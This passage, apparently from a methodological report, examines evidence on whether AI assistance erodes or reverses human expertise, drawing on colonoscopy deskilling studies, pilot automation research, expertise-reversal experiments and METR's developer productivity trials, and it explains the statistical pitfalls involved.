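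The insurer would still have to check that claims and handlers had not changed in the meantime. Claims the fault did not affect could help here. If handlers' error rate on those claims had also risen, by 5 points, the estimate would fall to 25 points, provided the assistant's correct advice had not affected that error rate.

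## Unassisted performance before and after automation

Most participants in the withdrawal experiments had little established skill to lose, and the customer-support outages each lasted only hours. Experienced doctors and airline pilots are better subjects for testing skill atrophy, because they mastered their work without automation and still do some of it unaided. But researchers have mostly observed these professionals without controlling who used automation, so a decline may have other causes.

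### Colonoscopies on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in November and December 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres had joined a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening, in which the AI processor switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The date therefore determined whether a patient's doctor had AI help, even if the patient came for diagnosis or a check-up rather than screening.

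The researchers compared unassisted procedures on these diagnostic patients in the three months before AI became available with those in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures with AI available, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Procedures | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
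|---|---|---|
| before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, the odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). Before AI, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.284/0.716, or about 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives about 0.27, which corresponds to a detection rate of 21.5 percent, so the adjustment did not shrink the fall.

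Because the date determined whether the AI was on, the last two rows of the table should be broadly comparable. But the reported decline is the difference between the first two rows, and patients were not randomly split between those. Doctors also found adenomas in fewer patients with AI in the winter than without it in the autumn, although chance could explain that difference. If it doesn't, either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else lowered detection on all days.

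### Other explanations for the fall

The later patients were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45 percent, up from 38), which should raise it. The adjustment accounts for these differences only roughly, since it splits patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over.

A bigger gap in the records is that 37 percent of patients had no known reason for the procedure. Patients returning for a check after earlier growths are much more likely to have new ones. In a Norwegian study discussed below, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of returning patients and 30 percent of patients with symptoms. At those rates, the share of returning patients would have to drop by about 22 percentage points to lower detection by six points. The recorded share in Poland rose from 15 to 17 percent. For the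 overall share to drop enough, at least 70 percent of the patients with no known reason would have had to be returning patients before AI, and none afterwards. Referral reasons alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, though several smaller differences together might.

Staff might also have booked higher-risk patients on days when the AI was on. That would lower the detection rate on the other days without changing the overall rate. Across all 1,382 later procedures, the rate was 24.0 percent, still well below 28.4 percent, so booking can't be the full explanation.

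It is less clear how procedures entered the study. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the article does not describe patient selection in detail. The article also does not explain why the four centres contributed such similar numbers of procedures before AI (197, 198, 199 and 201). This would be a remarkable coincidence if each centre had included every eligible procedure over about three months. If each instead supplied about 200 records, the results could depend on how staff chose them.

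In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a heavier workload may have tired the doctors or left them less time. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues attribute this mainly to Poland's suspension of its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The doctors may therefore have replaced screening colonoscopies with diagnostic ones, in which case their total workload rose much less than the number of procedures in the study. The study did not record withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, which could have shown whether the doctors were hurrying.

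The comparison is also between autumn and winter, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and wider trends among the possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues reply that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much over a short period for reasons other than AI. But the same argument makes it less likely that AI eroded their skill in three months.

The decline was also uneven. In the two centres with the highest initial rates, detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent and from 29.4 to 21.0 percent. In the other two, it fell from 22.9 to 19.0 percent and from 21.7 to 20.9 percent. Better doctors may have had more skill to lose, or the first two centres' initial rates may have been high by chance, which the researchers acknowledge. The rate for the five female doctors fell by 15.1 percentage points and the rate for the 14 men by 2.9, a change that could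 easily be due to chance. There is no obvious reason AI would affect women so much more, so a few individuals may account for the difference. The statistical model includes differences in doctors' detection rates but seems to treat the effect of AI as the same for all of them. If the effect varied, the interval around the odds ratio is too narrow.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the decline, disuse explains it poorly, because the doctors performed 47 percent of the later procedures without AI and so still had regular unaided practice. Habits can change faster than skill, and a doctor used to on-screen markers may search less actively without them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the image when AI was marking polyps, but it does not establish that the habit persists once the AI is off.

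If doctors had become more likely to overlook each adenoma, they should also have found fewer adenomas per patient among those who had at least one. They found an average of 1.91 in these patients before AI and 1.92 afterwards. This fits better with fewer patients having adenomas than with doctors losing skill, but the margin of error is about 0.35 either way, so a moderate loss of skill is still possible.

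Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the study in a letter of the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which the journal published in December 2025. They propose that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They call this "skill reallocation" and write that the study shows it already happening, but the study does not show this because Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether doctors improved at any other task.

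Another letter raised the problem of serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas and do not count towards the detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that including these lesions might reveal a larger loss, because they take more mental effort to detect. The researchers also describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for clinical studies to find out whether the effect is real. This is more cautious than the original article, which took the fall to suggest "a detrimental effect on endoscopist capability".

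### Subtracting a shared trend

A group of doctors who never used AI would have helped to separate its effect from everything else that changed that winter. The comparison is a difference-in-differences, the method used in the customer-support study. In this example, the second row is invented:

| Unassisted procedures | Autumn | Winter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| centres that introduced AI | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |
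| similar centres without AI | 28.0% | 24.0% | −4.0 |
| difference between the changes | | | −2.0 |

The change at the AI centres combines the effect of AI with a trend shared by all the centres. The change at the other centres reflects only the trend, so subtracting it from the change at the AI centres leaves the effect of AI. Here the trend accounts for four of the six points, leaving an effect of two points. If the other centres had stayed at 28.0 percent, the effect would be six points.

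For this to work in Poland, the comparison doctors would have had to examine similar patients in the same months and be affected equally by the suspension of screening. Data from several earlier quarters would help check whether the two groups' detection rates normally rose and fell together. The groups should also start with similar rates. If detection fell by a fifth everywhere, centres at 40 percent would lose 8 percentage points and centres at 20 percent would lose 4, so subtracting one loss from the other would produce a false effect of 4 points.

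Difference-in-differences does not remove the effects of other changes that affected only the AI centres. Osmani points out that new technology often arrives with new workflows, which the study did not measure. If AI and a new booking system arrived at the same centres in the same week, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of the booking system.

A comparison group also adds uncertainty. If the second group were as large as the first, the margin of error around the six-point fall would grow from 4.5 to 6.3 points, so the interval would include zero. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true six-point effect, researchers would need about 1,700 procedures per group in each season, autumn and winter, and more if the effect varied between doctors.

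Steering the camera could serve as a further check, because the software only marks growths. Tiredness might affect both steering and detection, while reliance on AI should affect only detection. Doctors failed to reach the far end of the bowel in 4 of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and 8 of 648 afterwards, which is too few failures to tell whether steering also got worse.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

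*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
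|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The inexperienced doctors' rate appears to have risen by more than four points between the first and last phases, yet their odds ratio is close to 1. The two results differ because three doctors, all with below-average rates at the start, did few procedures in the last phase. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before AI, this shift in who did the procedures would have raised the group's average from 31.9 to 35.8 percent. An employer that compares averages from a log has to check for similar shifts in who did the work.

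For the experienced doctors, the interval is compatible with a final rate of about 23 to 31 percent. That rules out a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but the Polish estimate is also uncertain. The difference between the two odds ratios, 0.69 and 0.93, could be due to chance (p is about 0.07). The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor would be more likely to miss.

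The studies also differed in when they tested doctors. Doctors in Poland alternated between days with and without AI, while those in Norway stopped using it before the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after AI is removed. Comparing each doctor's first 20 procedures after AI is removed with later ones could test this, since a temporary loss should be largest at the start.

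The Norwegian study had no comparison group either. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, and doctors early in their careers would normally improve over that time. Their adjusted result was flat, so they may have learned less than they normally would have.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) found no decline in unassisted detection between 2021 and 2023 at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had high detection rates before AI even improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons unrelated to AI, which could mask a loss caused by AI.

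Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the same study found 31 invasive cancers without AI but only 16 with it, in equally large groups of patients. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so AI would have made little difference to whether doctors noticed them. The team thinks it more likely that the patients differed in ways the study did not measure. This is plausible, but it would mean that matching patients on their records did not make the groups fully comparable. The mix of patients examined without AI could also have changed over the three years.

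### What researchers recorded in the cockpit

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes an Airbus landing at East Midlands airport in England. The crew had turned off the autopilot but kept the flight director, a display that tells pilots how to steer. They had not selected its approach mode, so it did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft was slightly too high. They then turned off the flight director, but the pilot could not hold a steady approach. The aircraft lost too much speed, landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway.

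The crew first failed to notice what the automation was not doing, and the pilot then struggled to control the aircraft by hand. The first problem was one of situation awareness, which means knowing where the aircraft is, what state it is in and what has to happen next. Researchers have tested both situation awareness and manual flying in simulators. Their studies include Ebbatson's 2010 journal article, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) and *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016).

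| Study | Main measures | Measure of recent practice | What was weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebbatson | control movements, flight path, airspeed and an examiner's grade | recent hand-flying | airspeed control, in pilots with less recent practice |
| Casner and colleagues | errors in course, speed and altitude; navigation; diagnosis of faults | questionnaire | navigation and diagnosis, compared with hand control |
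| Haslbeck and Hoermann | deviation from the approach path | short-haul or long-haul fleet | precision, in long-haul pilots |

Ebbatson recorded control movements because flight-path measures can miss differences in skill. Two pilots may follow the same path, one with a few smooth movements and the other with constant small corrections. Frequency analysis measures how much of the recorded control movement is slow and how much is rapid. As with Bainbridge's plant operators, fewer adjustments may be a sign of skill.

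In Ebbatson's final study, an examiner judged that many pilots flew a demanding manual task poorly. Recent hand-flying predicted performance better than total manual flying over a career. Haslbeck and Hoermann found a similar pattern among 126 randomly selected pilots who flew an approach without autopilot or flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path. Recent practice also predicted performance better than time since flight school did.

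### Hand control and situation awareness

Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours. All had received considerable training in basic instrument flying, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. None still practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

The pilots mostly controlled the aircraft well by hand. When they flew an arrival by hand without the flight director, they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude on 5 of 48. They had more trouble controlling speed during a missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away.

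Navigating without the flight computer went much worse. Fifteen of the 16 pilots could still tune the radio beacon, so they remembered how to operate the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the automatic warnings:

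| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| all airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered a stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, so a test that recorded only detection would have missed the difficulty that came afterwards. When one altimeter was faulty, the others in the cockpit were correct. All five pilots who did not check them left their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked them.

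A single flight-path score can confuse the two abilities. During the navigation exercise, four pilots failed to begin descents that they had read aloud from the chart, and their altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet. A pilot who stayed within 50 feet of the old altitude would seem unable to control the aircraft if scored against the correct altitude, even though they had held their intended altitude very accurately. Researchers therefore have to record the pilot's intended flight path as well as the actual one, since more practice at holding an altitude would not help someone who had forgotten to descend.

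Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots preserve these mental skills by following what the automation is doing. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, 95% confidence interval about 0.09 to 0.83, 16 pilots). The researchers measured attention and errors in the same session, so the errors may have come from distraction that day rather than a lasting loss of skill.

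### Where the pilot studies disagree

Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' manual control survives long use of automation reasonably well, while Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that it erodes. They disagree partly because they scored it differently. Casner and colleagues counted a speed error only if it exceeded 10 knots, so if a pilot's typical error grew from 2 knots to 8, their count would stay at zero, but an average deviation would quadruple. But they also describe the pilots as somewhat rusty and recommend more practice.

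Casner and colleagues also found no reliable link between recent practice and manual control, but only two of their pilots ever practised with all the aids off. Haslbeck and Hoermann studied far more pilots, with a clearer difference in how much they practised. However, long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in age, fatigue or the aircraft they usually fly, and they were not randomly assigned to fleets.

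None of these studies compared pilots with their own earlier scores, so they provide only indirect evidence of atrophy. The navigation and fault tests included no group of pilots who regularly worked without automation, so we don't know how many errors such pilots would have made, and the faults may be difficult for anyone.

An airline could get better evidence by giving its pilots the same manual test every six months. It could then compare the change in scores among short-haul pilots who moved to long-haul flights with the change among similar colleagues who stayed. Separate scores for hand control, navigation and fault diagnosis would show which ability had declined. The comparison would measure the effect of the whole move, including longer flights and fewer landings. To isolate the effect of automation, the airline would have to vary how much pilots flew by hand within the same fleet.

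## Comparisons of novices and experts

The studies of doctors and pilots asked whether skilled people get worse. To test expertise reversal, researchers compare how the same help affects people with different levels of skill. Educational psychologists have run such experiments with learners since the 1990s. There is much less evidence about AI assistants, and some of the best-known studies included only experts.

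### Why guidance can hinder someone who already knows

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect by what directs a person's attention while they work on a problem, which in experts is organised knowledge in long-term memory. Novices lack this knowledge and have to search by trial and error, which fills working memory and leaves little room for learning. A worked example, which sets out a solution step by step, takes the place of the missing knowledge.

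An expert who studies the same worked example has two sets of directions for the same steps and has to "relate and reconcile" them, which also uses up working memory. The example therefore reduces the mental load on the novice but adds to the expert's.

According to Kalyuga, guidance is most likely to harm experts when they can't avoid processing it. An assistant that responds only when asked may therefore harm experts less than one that fills the screen with unrequested suggestions.

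In this research, an expert is someone fluent in a particular class of tasks, so Kalyuga allows that preschool children can be experts at folding paper. By this definition, a claims handler with twenty years' experience of storm damage claims may be a novice at cyber insurance. To test for expertise reversal, the insurer would have to grade its handlers on each type of claim, because seniority is too broad a measure.

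### Worked examples and other classroom experiments

In a 2004 experiment by Kalyuga and Sweller, high-school students learned to calculate distances and projections in coordinate geometry. The researchers split them at the median score on a pretest. Some students in each half then studied worked examples, while others solved problems. On the final test, worked examples raised scores by 1.20 standard deviations in the weaker half and lowered them by 0.36 in the stronger half.

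Kalyuga's review lists this result with many others, including these:

| Help and comparison | Effect on less knowledgeable learners | Effect on more knowledgeable learners |
|---|---|---|
| worked examples or problem solving, in geometry | +1.20 | −0.36 |
| worked examples or problem solving, in programming relay circuits | +0.90 | +0.23 |
| wiring diagrams with or without explanations, tested on finding faults | +1.89 | −0.88 |
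| word definitions within a text or in a glossary | +0.30 | −0.53 |

In the relay-circuit experiment, the benefit shrank but did not reverse. In the experiment with definitions, the less knowledgeable group came from a primary school and the other from a university, so the two groups differed in much more than vocabulary. The wiring experiment is more convincing on this point because the researchers trained the same people from novices into relative experts and tested them along the way.

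In the geometry experiment, the effect of worked examples clearly depended on prior knowledge, but the results do not show that worked examples harmed the stronger students. Each half had only 21 students. If the stronger half was split about equally between the two methods, the 95 percent interval for the effect on those students runs from roughly −1.2 to +0.5, which includes zero. The experiment would have needed about 240 of the stronger students to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of −0.36.

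A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 176 results from 60 studies. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, more help raised the scores of learners with little prior knowledge by an average of 0.505 standard deviations, but on average lowered the scores of learners with more knowledge. The decrease was smaller than the increase, since The eLearning Coach reports that giving novices help mattered more than withholding it from experts. The size of the effect also varied with the subject and the learners' level of education.

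The finding that instructional guidance can help novices but hinder experts is well established, although the "experts" were mostly students who knew somewhat more than their classmates. An AI assistant's advice may also be wrong, whereas worked examples in textbooks seldom are.

### Tutoring software that withdraws its guidance

If guidance helps people only until they know the material, a tutor should withdraw it as they improve. LearnLab's *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?* describes a project that adds worked examples to the Cognitive Tutor, a program that coaches students through problems one step at a time. The project fades the examples, replacing worked steps with steps that the student has to solve, at a pace that suits each student. The researchers aimed to show that examples are better at the start of learning, even compared with solving problems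 with the tutor's support.

To fade guidance for each student, the software needs a running estimate of what the student has mastered. Cognitive Tutors usually obtain one from the answers in their logs by a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it tracks the probability p that they do. It also uses three fixed rates: g, the chance of guessing correctly without the skill; s, the chance of slipping up despite having it; and t, the chance of learning the skill at each step. After a correct answer, the probability becomes

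p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

and after a wrong answer it becomes

p′ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The software then allows for learning by adding t(1 − p′).

For a student with p = 0.40, g = 0.2, s = 0.1 and t = 0.15, a correct answer raises the estimate to 0.75, and the allowance for learning brings it to 0.79. A second correct answer takes it to 0.95, at which point many tutors would treat the skill as mastered and stop offering worked steps. If the first answer had been wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 0.22.

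These estimates can be wrong about individual students. If the chance of a correct guess is 0.2, then 4 percent of students who lack the skill will guess correctly twice in a row even if they learn nothing, and the tutor will withdraw guidance they still need.

Logs from a fading tutor are also poorly suited to detecting expertise reversal, even though they record both skill estimates and guidance. The tutor gives full guidance to students with low estimates and almost none to those with high ones, so the log has no cases of skilled students working with full guidance. Skilled students will do better with little guidance than weak students do with plenty, but that would be true even if guidance helped everyone. Researchers could solve this by having the tutor keep showing worked steps to a few randomly chosen students after their skill estimates reach 0.95.

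### A trial with experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI assistance run by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial does not prove expertise reversal, though commentators could easily mistake it for proof. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average.

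When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

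The gap between belief and measurement affects how to interpret usage logs. These developers were free to ignore the AI but used it in more than four-fifths of the recorded tasks that allowed it, and an employer would have been wrong to take that frequent use as a sign of benefit.

To find out how developers spent their time, the researchers watched 143 hours of screen recordings and labelled what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. They discarded recordings that were faulty, showed developers breaking the rules, or differed too much in length from the time the developer had reported, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4 percent waiting for it, and some of the rest writing prompts. They were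 also idle for somewhat longer.

### Why the slowdown does not show expertise reversal

The trial had no novices, so we can't tell whether AI would have helped less skilled people. If newcomers to the same projects had also been 19 percent slower with AI, we would naturally conclude that the tools of early 2025 were poorly suited to those projects.

METR's trial lacks novices, and taking them from another study would mix the effect of the developer's experience with the effect of the task. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which AI made developers 56 percent faster, and they note that their own participants had far more experience of the code they were working on. But the tasks also differed. Peng's developers had to build a very basic web server from scratch, while the projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

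The recordings also suggest simpler explanations for the slowdown than a conflict between guidance and knowledge. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing takes about 11 of the 119 minutes (9 percent) and waiting takes about 5 (4 percent), which together come close to the 19 extra minutes. This is a rough estimate, because AI also saved some time on coding and searching, and prompting added some. Still, the waiting has nothing to do with expertise, since a novice waits just as long for the model to respond.

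Reviewing is more ambiguous, because a recording shows that a developer is reading the AI's code but not whether they are comparing its approach with the one they had in mind or looking for mistakes. Part of reviewing may be the reconciling that Kalyuga described, but part of it was repair. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes to its code.

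Reviewing can also slow down whole companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. These results cover everyone's code, so the extra reviewing is not limited to experts using AI on projects they know well.

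One result from METR's trial does suggest that expertise matters. For the later half of the tasks, developers rated their familiarity with each type of work. AI slowed them down more on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones, and more on tasks they could do from memory than on those that required documentation. This comparison is close to Kalyuga's narrow sense of expertise, since the same developer can be an expert on one task and a beginner on the next. One developer reported that AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at using Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone changes the code.

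Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence and warn that the trial was too small for reliable subgroup analysis. Familiar tasks may also differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways, such as depending more on unwritten project knowledge that the AI doesn't have. To test expertise reversal properly, researchers would have to give newcomers and long-standing developers the same tasks in the same project, and randomly allow AI for some of them.

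In *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 19 novices and seven clinical experts guide a biopsy needle into a model of a pelvis while wearing a headset that could display three kinds of visual guidance. Each participant worked with every combination of the three, including none. A line showing the needle's path made novices more accurate, while experts worked faster with a window that revealed the anatomy around the target. The two groups therefore benefited from different guidance, but this does not show that guidance that helps novices harms experts. With only seven experts, the study could easily have missed such a harm.

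### What happened when METR repeated the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the resulting data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. These are the estimates from the two trials, as given by METR (2026):

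| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The point estimates changed from a slowdown to a speed-up, although both later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true benefit was probably larger than these estimates.

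The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the trial would have made them do half their tasks without it. Among participants, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

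The measured time saving from AI can be much smaller if developers withhold tasks on which it would help. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time on three of them but saves none on the other seven. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15 percent. If the developer withholds two of the three tasks on which AI would help, the remaining eight take 16 hours by hand and 15 with AI, and the measured saving is 6 percent.

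Developers had also begun to select tasks in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for selection in the second trial. The correction raises the estimated overall speed-up from 6 to 20 percent, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large benefits.

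Selection continued after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks when they have to do them by hand, the average time without AI looks too short, and the time saved by using AI looks too small. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how much time each task had taken.

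One remedy is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them to an older model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. With this design, participants couldn't hold back tasks or be required to work without AI. But because everyone used AI, the pilot can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI, so it doesn't test expertise reversal.

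### How 20 professionals used the same agent

The October 2026 study by Ma and colleagues included both experts and novices. The experts tended to steer an AI agent, while the novices tended to delegate to it. All 20 participants spent 30 minutes on a task that a software company had used to hire data scientists. They had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data that did not record who had left. They all used the same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

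The data had no record of departures, so participants had to invent a substitute, and the agent tended to build it from the same facts it then used to make predictions. Such a model appears to be more than 90 percent accurate but has only predicted its own inputs. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a model, 11 had this flaw, and none of the 11 people who submitted them noticed it.

| Measure | 8 experts | 12 novices |
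|---|---|---|
| produced a working analysis with example results | 2 people | 6 people |
| validity of the work | 59% | 50% |
| understanding of the work afterwards | 51% | 22% |

The novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete, but the novices understood less of what was in them. Two designers handed in fully complete notebooks and scored zero on understanding. Involvement seems to matter as well as expertise. People who kept more control of the decisions tended to understand the result better (a correlation of 0.73) but finish less of the work (−0.59). One expert delegated the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reading what they had produced.

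Nobody did the main task without AI, so, as in the mammography experiment with wrong suggestions, we can't tell what each group would have achieved alone. The agent may have helped both groups, or it may have held the experts back. The completeness scores alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the agent reversed the usual order of novices and experts, or that experts should work without it.

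The participants also rated their own expertise, and the experts tended to trust AI more than the novices did. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses.

### False signs of expertise reversal

Even when a study includes novices, experts and an unaided comparison, errors in measuring skill can produce a convincing but false expertise reversal. An earlier example showed that luck on a test can make an assistant seem to help weaker handlers more. Such luck can also make the assistant seem to harm stronger handlers.

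People who score very high on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, partly because good luck contributed to the first score. The size of this effect, called regression to the mean, depends on the correlation between the tests. In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, a meta-analysis of 8,776 results, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.53 between what people know before and after instruction.

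Suppose the insurer's handlers average 70 points on a test, and their scores before and after six months correlate at 0.53. A handler who first scored 85 was 15 points above average, and we should expect that handler to score about 8 points above average the second time (0.53 × 15), or 78. Now suppose that the assistant adds exactly 5 points to everyone's second score:

| First score | Second score without the assistant | Second score with the assistant | Apparent gain with the assistant | True effect |
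|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 62 | 67 | +12 | +5 |
| 85 | 78 | 83 | −2 | +5 |

An insurer that gave everyone the assistant and compared scores before and after would have only the third column, and would conclude that the assistant helped weak handlers by 12 points and harmed strong ones by 2. If it had randomly withheld the assistant from some handlers, it could subtract the second column from the third and find the same 5-point benefit at both levels.

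In a randomised experiment, errors in measuring skill tend to hide a reversal. Suppose that help raises novices' scores by 10 points and lowers experts' by 6, but a short pretest misclassifies 40 percent of each group. The average effect in the group labelled "expert" is then 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 10 = +0.4, which hides the harm to experts. Splitting a class at its median, as in the geometry experiment, makes such errors likely because many students score near the dividing line.

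Ceiling effects can hide an expert's gains and even make them look like losses. For example, an expert working alone might decide every simple claim correctly and 60 percent of complex ones. With the assistant, the expert gets 98 percent of simple claims and 75 percent of complex ones right. On an even mix, accuracy rises from 80 to 86.5 percent. But a test made up only of simple claims would show a fall of 2 points, because the expert already gets them all right and the assistant can only add mistakes.

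The completeness scores of the 20 professionals may have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues state that the task had no floor or ceiling effects, but also that scores clustered at both ends of the scale. At least three novices had full marks, and three of the 20 notebooks scored zero.

Experts often get harder work, which can create a reversal even if the assistant's effect doesn't depend on skill. Suppose an insurer's assistant raises anyone's accuracy by 10 points on simple claims and lowers it by 5 points on complex ones. If 90 percent of the novices' claims are simple, they gain 8.5 points on average. If only 20 percent of the experts' claims are simple, they lose 2 points. If the insurer compared the two groups separately on simple and complex claims, it would find the same effects in both. In the customer-support study, the company gave chats to whichever agent was free, so harder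 customers are unlikely to explain the drop in quality among its best agents.

Chance can also make one set of tasks harder than another. In METR's first trial, tasks with AI allowed took 34 percent longer on a simple average of the times. Those tasks were slightly harder according to forecasts the developers made before the random assignment, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19 percent. The insurer could make the same correction if someone estimated each claim's difficulty before anyone knew who would decide it or whether the assistant would be on.

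## Ordinary usage logs without an experiment

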